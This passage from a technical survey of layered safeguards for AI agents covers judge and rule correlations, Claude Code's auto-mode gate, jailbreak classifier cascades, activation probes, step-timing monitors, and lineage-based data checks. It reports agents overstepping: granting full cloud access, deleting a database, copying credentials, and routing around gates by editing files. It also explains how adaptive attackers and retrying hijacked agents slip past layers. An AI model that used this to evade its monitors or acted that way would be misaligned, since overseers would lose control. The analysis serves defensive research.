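Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the second premise on five gates for agents' actions. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block.

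Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 of the 560, which is a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula above. The rules missed more on their own, 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

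Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so together they were worth about 1.3 independent layers. If an escalation to a human counts as a miss, any two of Yang's judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Counted the same way, all four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules with a single judge missed between 7 and 14. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

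These results somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because the developers tuned them on some of the test cases and patched them after seeing others. On cases from unfamiliar areas, such as cloud accounts and identity, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if a layer like that fails independently of a judge, it would still let through about half of what the judge misses. Yang also found no sign of correlation, but this does not prove independence, and the sample had at most 14 joint misses.

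Two judges from different companies can fail together because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose that both judges catch the easiest 80% of attacks and each misses half of the rest. Each judge then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if their errors on the hard attacks are independent, 5% of all attacks get past both judges. Their misses have a correlation of 0.44, although the judges share no flaw.

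It is uncertain how much of the real correlation comes from difficulty. Yang estimates 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate 71% for one of their models and 34% for the other. They also attacked the first model repeatedly without safeguards. The harmful requests it answered in one run correlated with those it answered in another at 0.62, roughly as strongly as results correlated between any two safeguards. A high correlation between two safeguards may therefore reflect the test questions more than the safeguards.

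Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a layer. When Yang added a pack of cloud rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A better test is to run the candidate layer on attacks that the present layers let through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives related advice on making models themselves safe, recommending that researchers prefer methods whose failures are likely to be uncorrelated with those of the leading methods.

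### Routes around a layer

The third premise fails when an action never reaches the check. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode, the action gate in Claude Code, on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its proper scope was not. The tasks involved no attacker, only agents that might overstep. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached auto mode's classifier, because they were edits inside the user's project. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

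The whole gate missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in this test. This was partly because the classifier never examined some of them, but it also missed 70.3% of those it did examine. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and they don't think their figure contradicts the 17% that Anthropic measured on real sessions.

A deliberate attacker can look for such gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that a check reading only one channel can't detect an attack that arrives entirely through another, so a rational attacker will use whichever channel has no check. The instruction hidden in an invoice, described earlier, is an example.

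A layer can also be in place but not working. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' memory, reports that when four defences were wrapped around one another, one component could no longer reach the memory it was meant to sort and failed on every question. The researchers noticed and fixed the fault because the component crashed, but they point out that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

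Safeguards that work alone can interfere with each other when combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the strong guard model and attacked the remaining six safeguards as one stack. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, attacks should have succeeded on 47% of harmful requests, but they succeeded on 57%. The best of the six alone allowed 65%, so more than half of the expected improvement disappeared. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than its stronger member. With all seven layers in place, the system should have refused 60% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, based on the separate tests. It refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The models are old and small, and newer stacks may behave better. But wherever the comparison was precise enough to show an error, the combined system did worse than predicted, which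 is a good reason to test the assembled pipeline before relying on it.

### What an attacker learns on the way

Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt needs about 10,000 attempts to get past both. An attacker who can tell, and can keep what got past the first layer while working on the second, may need only 200. The layers' error rates are the same in both cases. The cases differ in the fourth premise, the only one that can't be examined at all by testing on a fixed set of attacks.

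Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. A related limitation of Yang's results is that nobody in the study adapted to the gates. An attacker who can adapt will look for the actions that both layers miss, however few there are.

Operators can make this harder by giving the same refusal, after the same wait, whichever layer blocked the request, but honest users then get less help fixing a wrongly refused request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's gate instead gives the agent the reason for blocking an action so that the agent can look for a safer way, and a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. A hijacked agent receives the same explanation, but Claude Code's limit on blocked actions restricts how much it can learn by trying again.

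### A cascade that clears alarms: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode's gate has two stages, and Anthropic published the error rates of each in early 2026. In the first stage, a language model instructed to err towards blocking answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same material again, reasoning at length before it makes the final decision. Most actions need only the quick first stage, and the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

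| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged, and about 4% of the synthetic ones. As in the arithmetic above, requiring detectors to agree led to far fewer false alarms but more misses.

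The false positive figures are fairly precise because they come from 10,000 actions. The 17% is about 9 of 52, so it has the wide margin of error noted earlier (an exact 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%). The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to five or six actions. Its size is uncertain, but its direction isn't, since a stage that can only clear alarms can't reduce misses.

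Suppose the payments assistant had the same error rates. Each day, the second stage would remove about 810 false alarms and let through about one more hostile payment. At $3 per false alarm, the second stage is worth having as long as a missed hostile payment costs less than about $2,300. For larger payments, such as a $100,000 transfer, the firm would do better to treat the first stage's alarm as final or send it to a person, and it can still use the second stage for small ones, such as a $50 refund.

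In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for instance because a request to clean up a piece of work seemed to cover deleting its history. Extra reasoning doesn't supply the missing fact, and both stages work from the same material. Anthropic expects more from pairing the gate with the probe that scans tool outputs, because the gate never reads the text that may have hijacked the agent. That is a sensible reason to expect different failures, but the published figures don't include a joint miss rate for the two. The experiments on human approval address whether either does better than a person.

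### A cascade that keeps both scores: Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues, writing in January 2026 about Anthropic's defences against weapons-related jailbreaks, describe a cascade that combines the outputs of two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity that runs as the model writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of those escalated.

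For an escalated exchange, the final score is a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, their weighted sum is 0.65, and a system that blocks anything above zero would block the exchange. Under auto mode's rule, the classifier's negative score would have cleared it. With a sum, a high score from the first stage can outweigh a mildly negative score from the second.

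Averaging two scores helps most when they err on different cases. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the small classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with those of a second, even smaller classifier, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and the small classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone, and fewer than the two classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. The finding agrees with Yang's that a layer working in a different way adds more than another model of the same kind.

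The probe also greatly reduced the compute the system needs. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage, which accounted for about 77% of the compute because it had to process everything. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. In the table, the oldest system's compute is set to 100, and the intervals are 95% ranges calculated from the counts.

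| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Serious attacks per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0.036% |
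| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0.050% |

A serious attack here is one that got usable answers to more than five of eight target questions. The last system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the intervals overlap too much for the counts to establish this. One more success would have doubled its rate and put it level with the two systems above it. The four tests also differed in the models protected, and partly in the questions and bounties, so even larger counts would be hard to compare. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security.

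A bounty programme may also record few successes because the people able to break the system didn't take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak that got past the cascade of two classifiers and drew out near-full detail on every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports none for the final system, but that system faced only about a third as many attempts as the cascade.

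### Coding agents with and without a gate

Running the same attacks with a layer on and off shows more directly what that layer adds. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, did this in July 2026 in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each model. A successful attack would have led to an outcome such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment.

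| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The result of zero successful attacks is weak evidence for the gate, although it attracted the most attention. Without the gate, the attack success rate averaged 0.09% across three models, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so there was almost nothing left for the gate to stop. The zero is mainly due to the models. The Codex figures are more informative about gates. Attack success fell by about 70%, and 42 of 720 attempts still got through.

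Zero successes is also weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because ten runs of one scenario resemble one another. If only the 72 scenarios count as separate trials, a true success rate of about 4% could still have produced no successes. The attack designers tuned the scenarios against an older Claude model and then left them fixed, so no one adapted the attacks to the gate. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections in either company's product, and OpenAI released a new version of its gate soon after the test.

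Simon Willison, a developer and blogger who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, wrote that he would love the result to be true but wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack from outside the test set, published by the researcher Rehberger on 26 August, succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs.

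### Layers that detect nothing

All the layers described so far depend on recognising danger, so a danger that is hard enough to recognise can get past several of them at once. Other layers don't depend on this, because they limit what an agent can do whether or not anyone has attacked it.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine and the network. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't send data out, even if an attacker has fooled it. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The payments assistant could read invoices in a sandbox but not pay them.

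Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the attempt, but it would not have needed to if the agent's own credentials had lacked the power to grant that role. The drawback of least privilege is that someone has to work out in advance what each task needs. If they allow too little, legitimate work stops halfway, and operators who tire of that tend to grant more than is necessary.

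Fixed policy rules can limit effects directly. For example, a rule that the assistant may pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $6,000 a day without a person's agreement, doesn't depend on how anyone words the request. Yang's rules match patterns in the text of an action, so they are still detectors, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them. The payment rule reduces L, the size of the loss in the break-even rule. In the earlier example, with one hostile payment in 1,000, a $3 review was worth its cost only above $6,000, so the firm could do without the reviewer for payments within the limit. In exchange, large invoices wait for a person's agreement, and new suppliers wait for someone to add them to the list.

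People bypass rules they are no longer willing to put up with. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules. Its ban on sending code or secrets outside the organisation is firmer and allows no exceptions, but a classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under the ban.

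*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating agents with four layers of defence: signed messages between agents, a filter on text passing between them, restricted privileges, and a detector for unusual behaviour. Together, the layers cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. The signatures and the filter added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task. Restricting privileges added no delay during the task, because the operator sets the restrictions beforehand. The attacks that still succeeded took forms that the text checks didn't recognise.

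Limits of this kind help much less against jailbreaks that seek dangerous knowledge, because a model can explain how to make a pathogen more harmful without network access or special permissions. An operator can restrict who may use the model, but once a user has access, the defence depends mostly on refusals and detectors.

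## Monitoring at run time, and the delay it adds

Runtime monitoring means checking a system during a conversation or task, so it can catch an attack in progress, which testing before release and reading logs afterwards cannot do. Every check takes time, so the operator has to decide whether the user or the agent should wait for the result.

Some monitors read the text as the model writes it, while others use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. Monitors of agents often examine tool calls, the structured requests an agent uses to make a payment or run a command. A few monitors track the whole history of a task, because a step that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence. On the payments desk, only a monitor with that history could connect the account number in a proposed transfer to a stranger's email from the same morning.

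### Blocking and non-blocking checks

A blocking check holds an answer or action until the result is in, while a non-blocking check runs as the answer or action goes ahead. A non-blocking check delays honest users only if it raises an alarm, which makes it attractive for agents that take many steps.

Suppose a hijacked agent starts sending 1,000 customer records to an outside address at ten a second. A non-blocking monitor that takes four seconds stops it after about 40 records. If the agent makes a single $100,000 transfer instead, the same monitor raises the alarm four seconds after the money has gone. The firm can still stop the next transfer and phone the bank. In the break-even rule, r is the share of hostile actions that a check stops. For a single irreversible action, a non-blocking monitor that finishes too late has an r of zero, however accurate it is.

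*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case from July 2025 in which a coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during a routine migration. Its actions had looked harmless until the damage was done, so a monitor that waited for the result of each action would have raised the alarm too late. In their tests, Felicia and colleagues therefore had every monitor judge each action before it ran.

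An operator can use blocking checks for only some actions. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) suggests sending deletions, outside network requests and financial transactions to a language-model judge, and giving low-risk calls, such as file reads, only a quick check by a small language model. In Ge's tests the quick check took about 0.2 seconds but caught fewer than 10% of malicious calls, so the low-risk calls would go almost unchecked. That is reasonable if they are low-risk. But reading a confidential file is harmless only if the agent doesn't later send the contents anywhere, so sending them needs a stronger check.

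### How delays add up

If checks run one after another, the request waits for the sum of their times. If they run in parallel, it waits for the slowest:

series: delay = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

parallel: delay = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Three checks that take 50, 200 and 900 milliseconds (ms) add 1,150 ms if run in series but 900 ms if run in parallel. When times vary, the average parallel delay is longer than the average time of the check that is usually slowest. Suppose two checks each take 50 ms half the time and 150 ms the other half, independently. Each averages 100 ms, but at least one is slow three times in four, so the pair averages 125 ms. A check on the prompt can also run while the model generates its answer, so the user waits only for any time the check still needs after the model finishes.

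A cascade is harder to summarise, because different requests go through different numbers of stages. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built one for jailbreaks with three stages: a list of text patterns, a classifier light enough for an ordinary processor, and a small neural network on a graphics processor. The classifier passes a prompt on only if its score, from 0 to 1, is within 0.15 of the midpoint. When the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, the first stage settled 17.8% of them, the second 80.4% and the third 1.9%. Majhi and colleagues give the expected delay as

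expected delay = 0.178 × ℓ₁ + 0.804 × ℓ₂ + 0.019 × ℓ₃

Here each ℓ has to be the total time for a prompt settled at that stage, including its time in earlier stages. An operator who has timed each stage separately should instead weight each time by the share of prompts that reach the stage. All prompts reach the first, about 82% the second and about 2% the third:

expected delay = t₁ + 0.82 × t₂ + 0.02 × t₃

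The patterns take less than 1 ms, the classifier took 49.4 ms in its own test, and the network took 24.3 ms. The formula predicts about 41 ms, but Majhi and colleagues measured 32.8 ms. The classifier must have taken less time than average on the prompts that reached it, perhaps because the patterns had already removed some of the longer ones.

The network alone took 24.3 ms, less time than the whole cascade. The cascade's advantage is cost, since the network needs a graphics processor and costs about $6.80 per million requests, against $2.77 for the classifier. On an ordinary processor, the network took 1,696 ms. The cascade was less accurate than the classifier alone, with an F1 of 0.911 against 0.968. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms.

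The average delay also hides the slowest requests. Suppose the 1.9% of prompts that reach the last stage went to a large-model judge that takes 3.9 seconds. The average delay would be only about 0.1 seconds, but one request in fifty would wait about four seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, would not reflect these waits either. If each step of an agent's task had a 1.9% chance of going to the judge, independently of the others, a fifty-step task would have a 62% chance (1 − 0.981⁵⁰) of at least one such wait. Users whose ordinary requests resemble attacks, such as security engineers, would wait far more often than others.

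### What measured checks cost and catch

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, timed checks for prompt injection at eBay. A small classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, took 44 ms on average. A large-model judge, GPT-5.5, took 3.9 seconds, including the time to send the request over the network. Ge timed judges that receive the user's task and the agent's proposed tool call, then answer "allow" or "block" with a one-sentence reason. In the table, the slow tail is the 95th percentile for eBay's checks and the 99th for Ge's. The tool-call results come from Ge's original Chinese test set.

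| Check | Median delay | Slow tail | Attacks missed | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Text, eBay* | | | | |
| Small classifier (Prompt Guard 2) | 38 ms | 70 ms | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Decision model (Jev) | 155 ms | 302 ms | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Large-model judge (GPT-5.5) | 3,476 ms | 6,604 ms | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| *Tool calls, Ge* | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 482 ms | 732 ms | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 883 ms | 1,499 ms | 1.8% | 9.7% |
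| GPT-4o-mini | 1,023 ms | 2,887 ms | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,981 ms | 3,207 ms | 3.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 2,779 ms | 4,610 ms | 8.1% | 1.9% |

The two halves of the table aren't comparable, because the attacks, the hardware and the material the checks read all differ. Within eBay's results, the slower checks missed fewer attacks at their default thresholds. But when Lan and colleagues set every threshold so that only 1% of honest cases raised an alarm, the small classifier caught 1.2% of attacks, the judge 8.4% and Jev 12.5%. An operator who needed false alarms to be that rare would gain nothing by choosing the judge over Jev, and the judge's average delay was about twenty times as long. Nearly all the honest cases came from Shire and Kim's deliberately difficult test set, so these checks would probably do better on a company's routine traffic. A version of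 the small classifier with a quarter of the parameters was no faster.

A fast first stage saves little time if it must pass most inputs on to a slower one. eBay's small classifier had to send 91.9% of its inputs to the judge for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks. At that setting, the average delay was 3.7 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for sending everything to the judge, and the system blocked 41% of honest inputs.

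In Ge's results, slower judges weren't reliably more accurate. Qwen2.5-14B took less than half as long as Qwen3.5-9B, missed fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms. The slower judge spent much of its time writing the reason for its verdict. When Ge cut the permitted answer from 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 10, the median delay fell from 1,981 to 303 ms. Misses rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%, and false alarms fell from 34.1% to 29.3%. An operator could ask for a reason only after the judge has decided to block a call, which would reduce the delay for legitimate calls and still give reviewers an explanation for the blocked ones.

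The cascade in the last row was slower than either of its judges alone because the first judge sent about 65% of the calls to the second. Half the calls in the test were malicious. If only 0.1% were, the first judge would send on about a third, nearly all of them false alarms. If the first judge gave short answers, about seven in ten honest calls would take roughly 0.3 seconds and the rest about 1.3 seconds.

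Checks that don't call a model add almost no delay. Ge ran 100 calls through a complete pipeline with a sandbox, a judge, signed permissions and an audit log. The median total was 980 ms. Starting the sandbox took about 1 ms, writing the log took 16.5 ms, and the judge took almost all the rest. To speed up the pipeline, an operator should therefore first reduce the number of model calls and the length of the model's answers. Removing the sandbox or the log would save little time.

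Ge's low miss rates don't show how well the judges would perform against a determined attacker, because GPT-4o-mini generated the test calls and no attacker adapted to the judges. When Ge wrote 30 evasive calls by hand, the GPT-4o-mini judge caught half of them, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each caught 63%.

### Probes that score an answer as the model writes it

The probe in Anthropic's cascade against weapons-related jailbreaks needs so little computation because it uses activations that the protected model has already computed. For every token, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000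 times as many. These figures measure computation, not delay, but a check this small should add hardly any delay.

Scoring every token creates a problem of its own. A long harmless answer gives the probe hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to stop the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over neighbouring tokens. In training, the average covers the latest 16:

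smoothed score = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Here zₜ is the score at token t. Suppose the probe flags an answer when the smoothed score rises above zero. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −1.25 and the answer continues. If the answer then turns harmful and every new token scores +2, the average passes zero at the ninth harmful token. Smoothing thus prevents a false alarm but lets a few more harmful tokens through. In use, the system replaces this window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

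The probe must also learn not to flag the harmless beginning of an answer that later becomes harmful. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the same opening might appear in one exchange labelled harmful and another labelled harmless. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to give that opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token in proportion to e^(smoothed score), so a token with a smoothed score of +2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. Training therefore penalises the probe heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange, but only lightly for treating the opening of a harmful one as harmless.

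Leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting let more attacks through, and leaving out both was worst. With both, and with activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of a stored set of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Using fewer layers gave worse results. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers, which is one reason to have a second stage that can dismiss its false alarms.

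The test counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed. A user might already have read the important part by then. An operator could hold back the latest 20 tokens until the probe has scored them. At 50 tokens a second, this would delay the start of the answer by 0.4 seconds and add no noticeable delay after that. A company that rents a model through an outside provider usually can't add its own probe, because it has no access to the model's activations.

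### How early the alarm comes

For an agent, the important moment is the first harmful step. Most tests record only whether a monitor flags a run, not when. Felicia and colleagues generated runs in which a coding agent departs from its task at a known step, for instance by copying credentials or giving itself extra permissions. The runs are evidence about agents that overstep, and they don't include an attacker who adapts to the monitor. The main measure is

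early intervention rate = bad runs flagged from the first harmful step to three steps later / all bad runs flagged

An alarm before the first harmful step doesn't count as a correct detection, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet. The table gives the results on 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones that were not used to develop the monitors. Its last column is the product of the first and third.

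| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Bad runs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |
| 847 pattern rules | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Rules, then judge | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |

The rules flagged most of the bad runs, but their first alarm came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because the patterns also match ordinary code. An alarm at a randomly chosen step would have had an early intervention rate of 24%. Shutting down the agent at the rules' first alarm would prevent much of the harm, but it would also end 78% of the clean runs. Putting the rules in front of the judge in a cascade worsened the judge's timing, because the cascade did not send it the rules' high-confidence false alarms.

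A three-step delay is too long if the first harmful step deletes a database. On the smaller set, the judge's median alarm came at the first harmful step, early enough for a blocking check. But the judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. It flagged 62% of bad runs, and 59% of those alarms came within the three-step window, so it flagged only 37% of bad runs in time, compared with 85% on the smaller set. Only 34% of its alarms on the larger set came at the first harmful step or the one after.

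Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger set's clean runs, which came from the same templates they had used to develop the rules. On that set, the judge flagged 36% of clean runs and the rules flagged 19%. The monitors' order on false alarms therefore differs between the two sets, although Felicia and colleagues consider the ranking unchanged. The judge had better timing on both sets, but its low false alarm rate on the smaller set may not carry over to other work.

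Giving the judge more history made it slower and didn't always help. With only the current step, it took 510 ms and had an early intervention rate of 52%. With the five preceding steps, it took 710 ms and the rate rose to 59%. With the whole history, it took 850 ms and the rate fell to 55%. In a separate comparison, having it reason before answering increased the delay from 320 to 890 ms and raised the rate by only two points. The two comparisons give different delays, 710 and 320 ms, for what seems to be the same set-up, so only the differences within each are reliable.

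### Following data from step to step

A monitor can use the history without making a model reread it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is wrong only because its contents came from the raw invoice rows.

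Their monitor keeps a record of where each file came from, called its lineage. It takes the record from the tools themselves and ignores the agent's account of what it did. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it:

sources of new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

This is cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Before an important action, the monitor works out the action's effect, compares it with the user's restrictions and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record is incomplete. Checks took a median of 24 ms and required no additional model calls.

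Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 proposed actions that broke the user's restrictions. It identified 107 of them (89.2%), cleared seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two. It caught 95% of violations that were evident from the action alone and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps.

They then used it as a blocking gate that stopped both violations and unknowns. In 120 malicious runs, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B carried out unauthorised actions in 52 (43.3%) without the gate and 6 (5.0%) with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. Both agents also completed fewer honest tasks with the gate. The first went from 104 of 120 to 100, and the second from 110 to 106.

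The balance would be different with fewer attacks. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 tasks were hostile, then at the first agent's rates the gate would prevent about four unauthorised actions and stop about 330 honest tasks, or roughly 87 for each action prevented. If each failed task cost $50, the gate would be worthwhile when an unauthorised action would lose $100,000, but not when it would lose $1,000. The honest tasks in the test closely resembled the attacks, so the gate might stop fewer in an ordinary workload. A difference of four tasks is also too small to give a precise rate.

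The full monitor caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% without the lineage record and 20% without any memory of earlier steps. Removing the comparison with the user's own restrictions reduced detection of these violations to 38% and tripled the false alarms. An attack strategy designed to evade the monitor, but fixed before the test, reduced detection to 75% and doubled the number of unauthorised actions, from 6 to 12. Hossain and colleagues used 24 attack templates with repeated runs, two small models and complete records of every tool's activity. A company would have to build that recording into each of its tools. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever was unknown, only 77% of honest tasks were completed.

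### What a flag can trigger

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Among the payments assistant's 109 alarms a day, there are about 11 false ones for every real one. If B is the cost of responding to a false alarm, and s is the share of flagged attacks that the response stops, the response is worth its cost when

s × L > 11 × B

A refusal stops the flagged action for good, so s is close to 1. In the earlier example, refusing an honest payment cost $200 in phone calls and annoyance to suppliers, so refusal is worthwhile for losses above about $2,200. Refusing a biology question may do the user less harm than that if the answer is easy to find elsewhere, and much more if the user's research depends on it.

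With a retry, the system rejects the action but lets the agent propose another. If a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the agent's time, B may be well under $1. But a hijacked agent can retry too. The payments detector misses 10% of attacks, so three independent attempts give the agent a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one past it. Retries help honest users only if the agent has another way to do the job. A genuine payment to a supplier's new account will look just as suspicious the second time, so someone will still have to phone the supplier.

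Sending blocked requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for Fable, lowers B, but the weaker model may still help an attacker. This works better for questions than for actions, because a $100,000 transfer moves the same amount whichever model makes it.

Holding the action for review takes the reviewer's time and delays the work, but a mistaken flag need not stop it permanently. The value of s then depends on how well the reviewer judges the case. A hold suits a payment that can wait until the afternoon, but not a hospital's emergency call. Ge also recommends automated rollback, in which the system reverses a flagged action instead of blocking it silently. After a false alarm, someone only has to restore the change, but rollback is no use for a leaked file or for money that has left the bank.

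Suspension stops all of the agent's work, so it also blocks later attacks that the detector would have missed. It also makes a false alarm far more disruptive, because every other task has to wait. If the payments desk works around the clock, there is an alarm for about every 13 minutes of work. Suspending the assistant for ten minutes each time would close the desk for more than 40% of the day. An operator who wants to use suspension needs a much rarer trigger, such as several serious alarms in one session.

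A system can vary its response with the strength of the evidence. Hossain and colleagues' gate treated an unknown action as a violation, which is why it stopped so much honest work when records were incomplete. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a clear statement of the missing evidence, while the gate continues to block clear violations automatically.

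## Which cases to escalate, and what the queue costs

A gate can allow a case, block it or, if the case is unclear, escalate it to a human reviewer. If the detector scores each case from 0 to 1, the operator needs two thresholds. The gate allows cases that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and escalates those in between. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more cases to the reviewer, who can handle only a limited number each day.

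### Calibration and discrimination

The right thresholds depend on what the scores mean. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the actions it scores at 0.3 are hostile. It discriminates well if it gives attacks higher scores than honest actions.

A detector can be well calibrated but rank actions badly, or the reverse. The payments assistant proposes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector that scored every action at 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish attacks from salary payments. One that scored every attack at 0.9 and every honest payment at 0.8 would rank them perfectly, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would block the honest payments too.

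Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To measure calibration error, they group inputs with similar scores, compare each group's average score with its share of attacks, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

### The classical rule for uncertain cases

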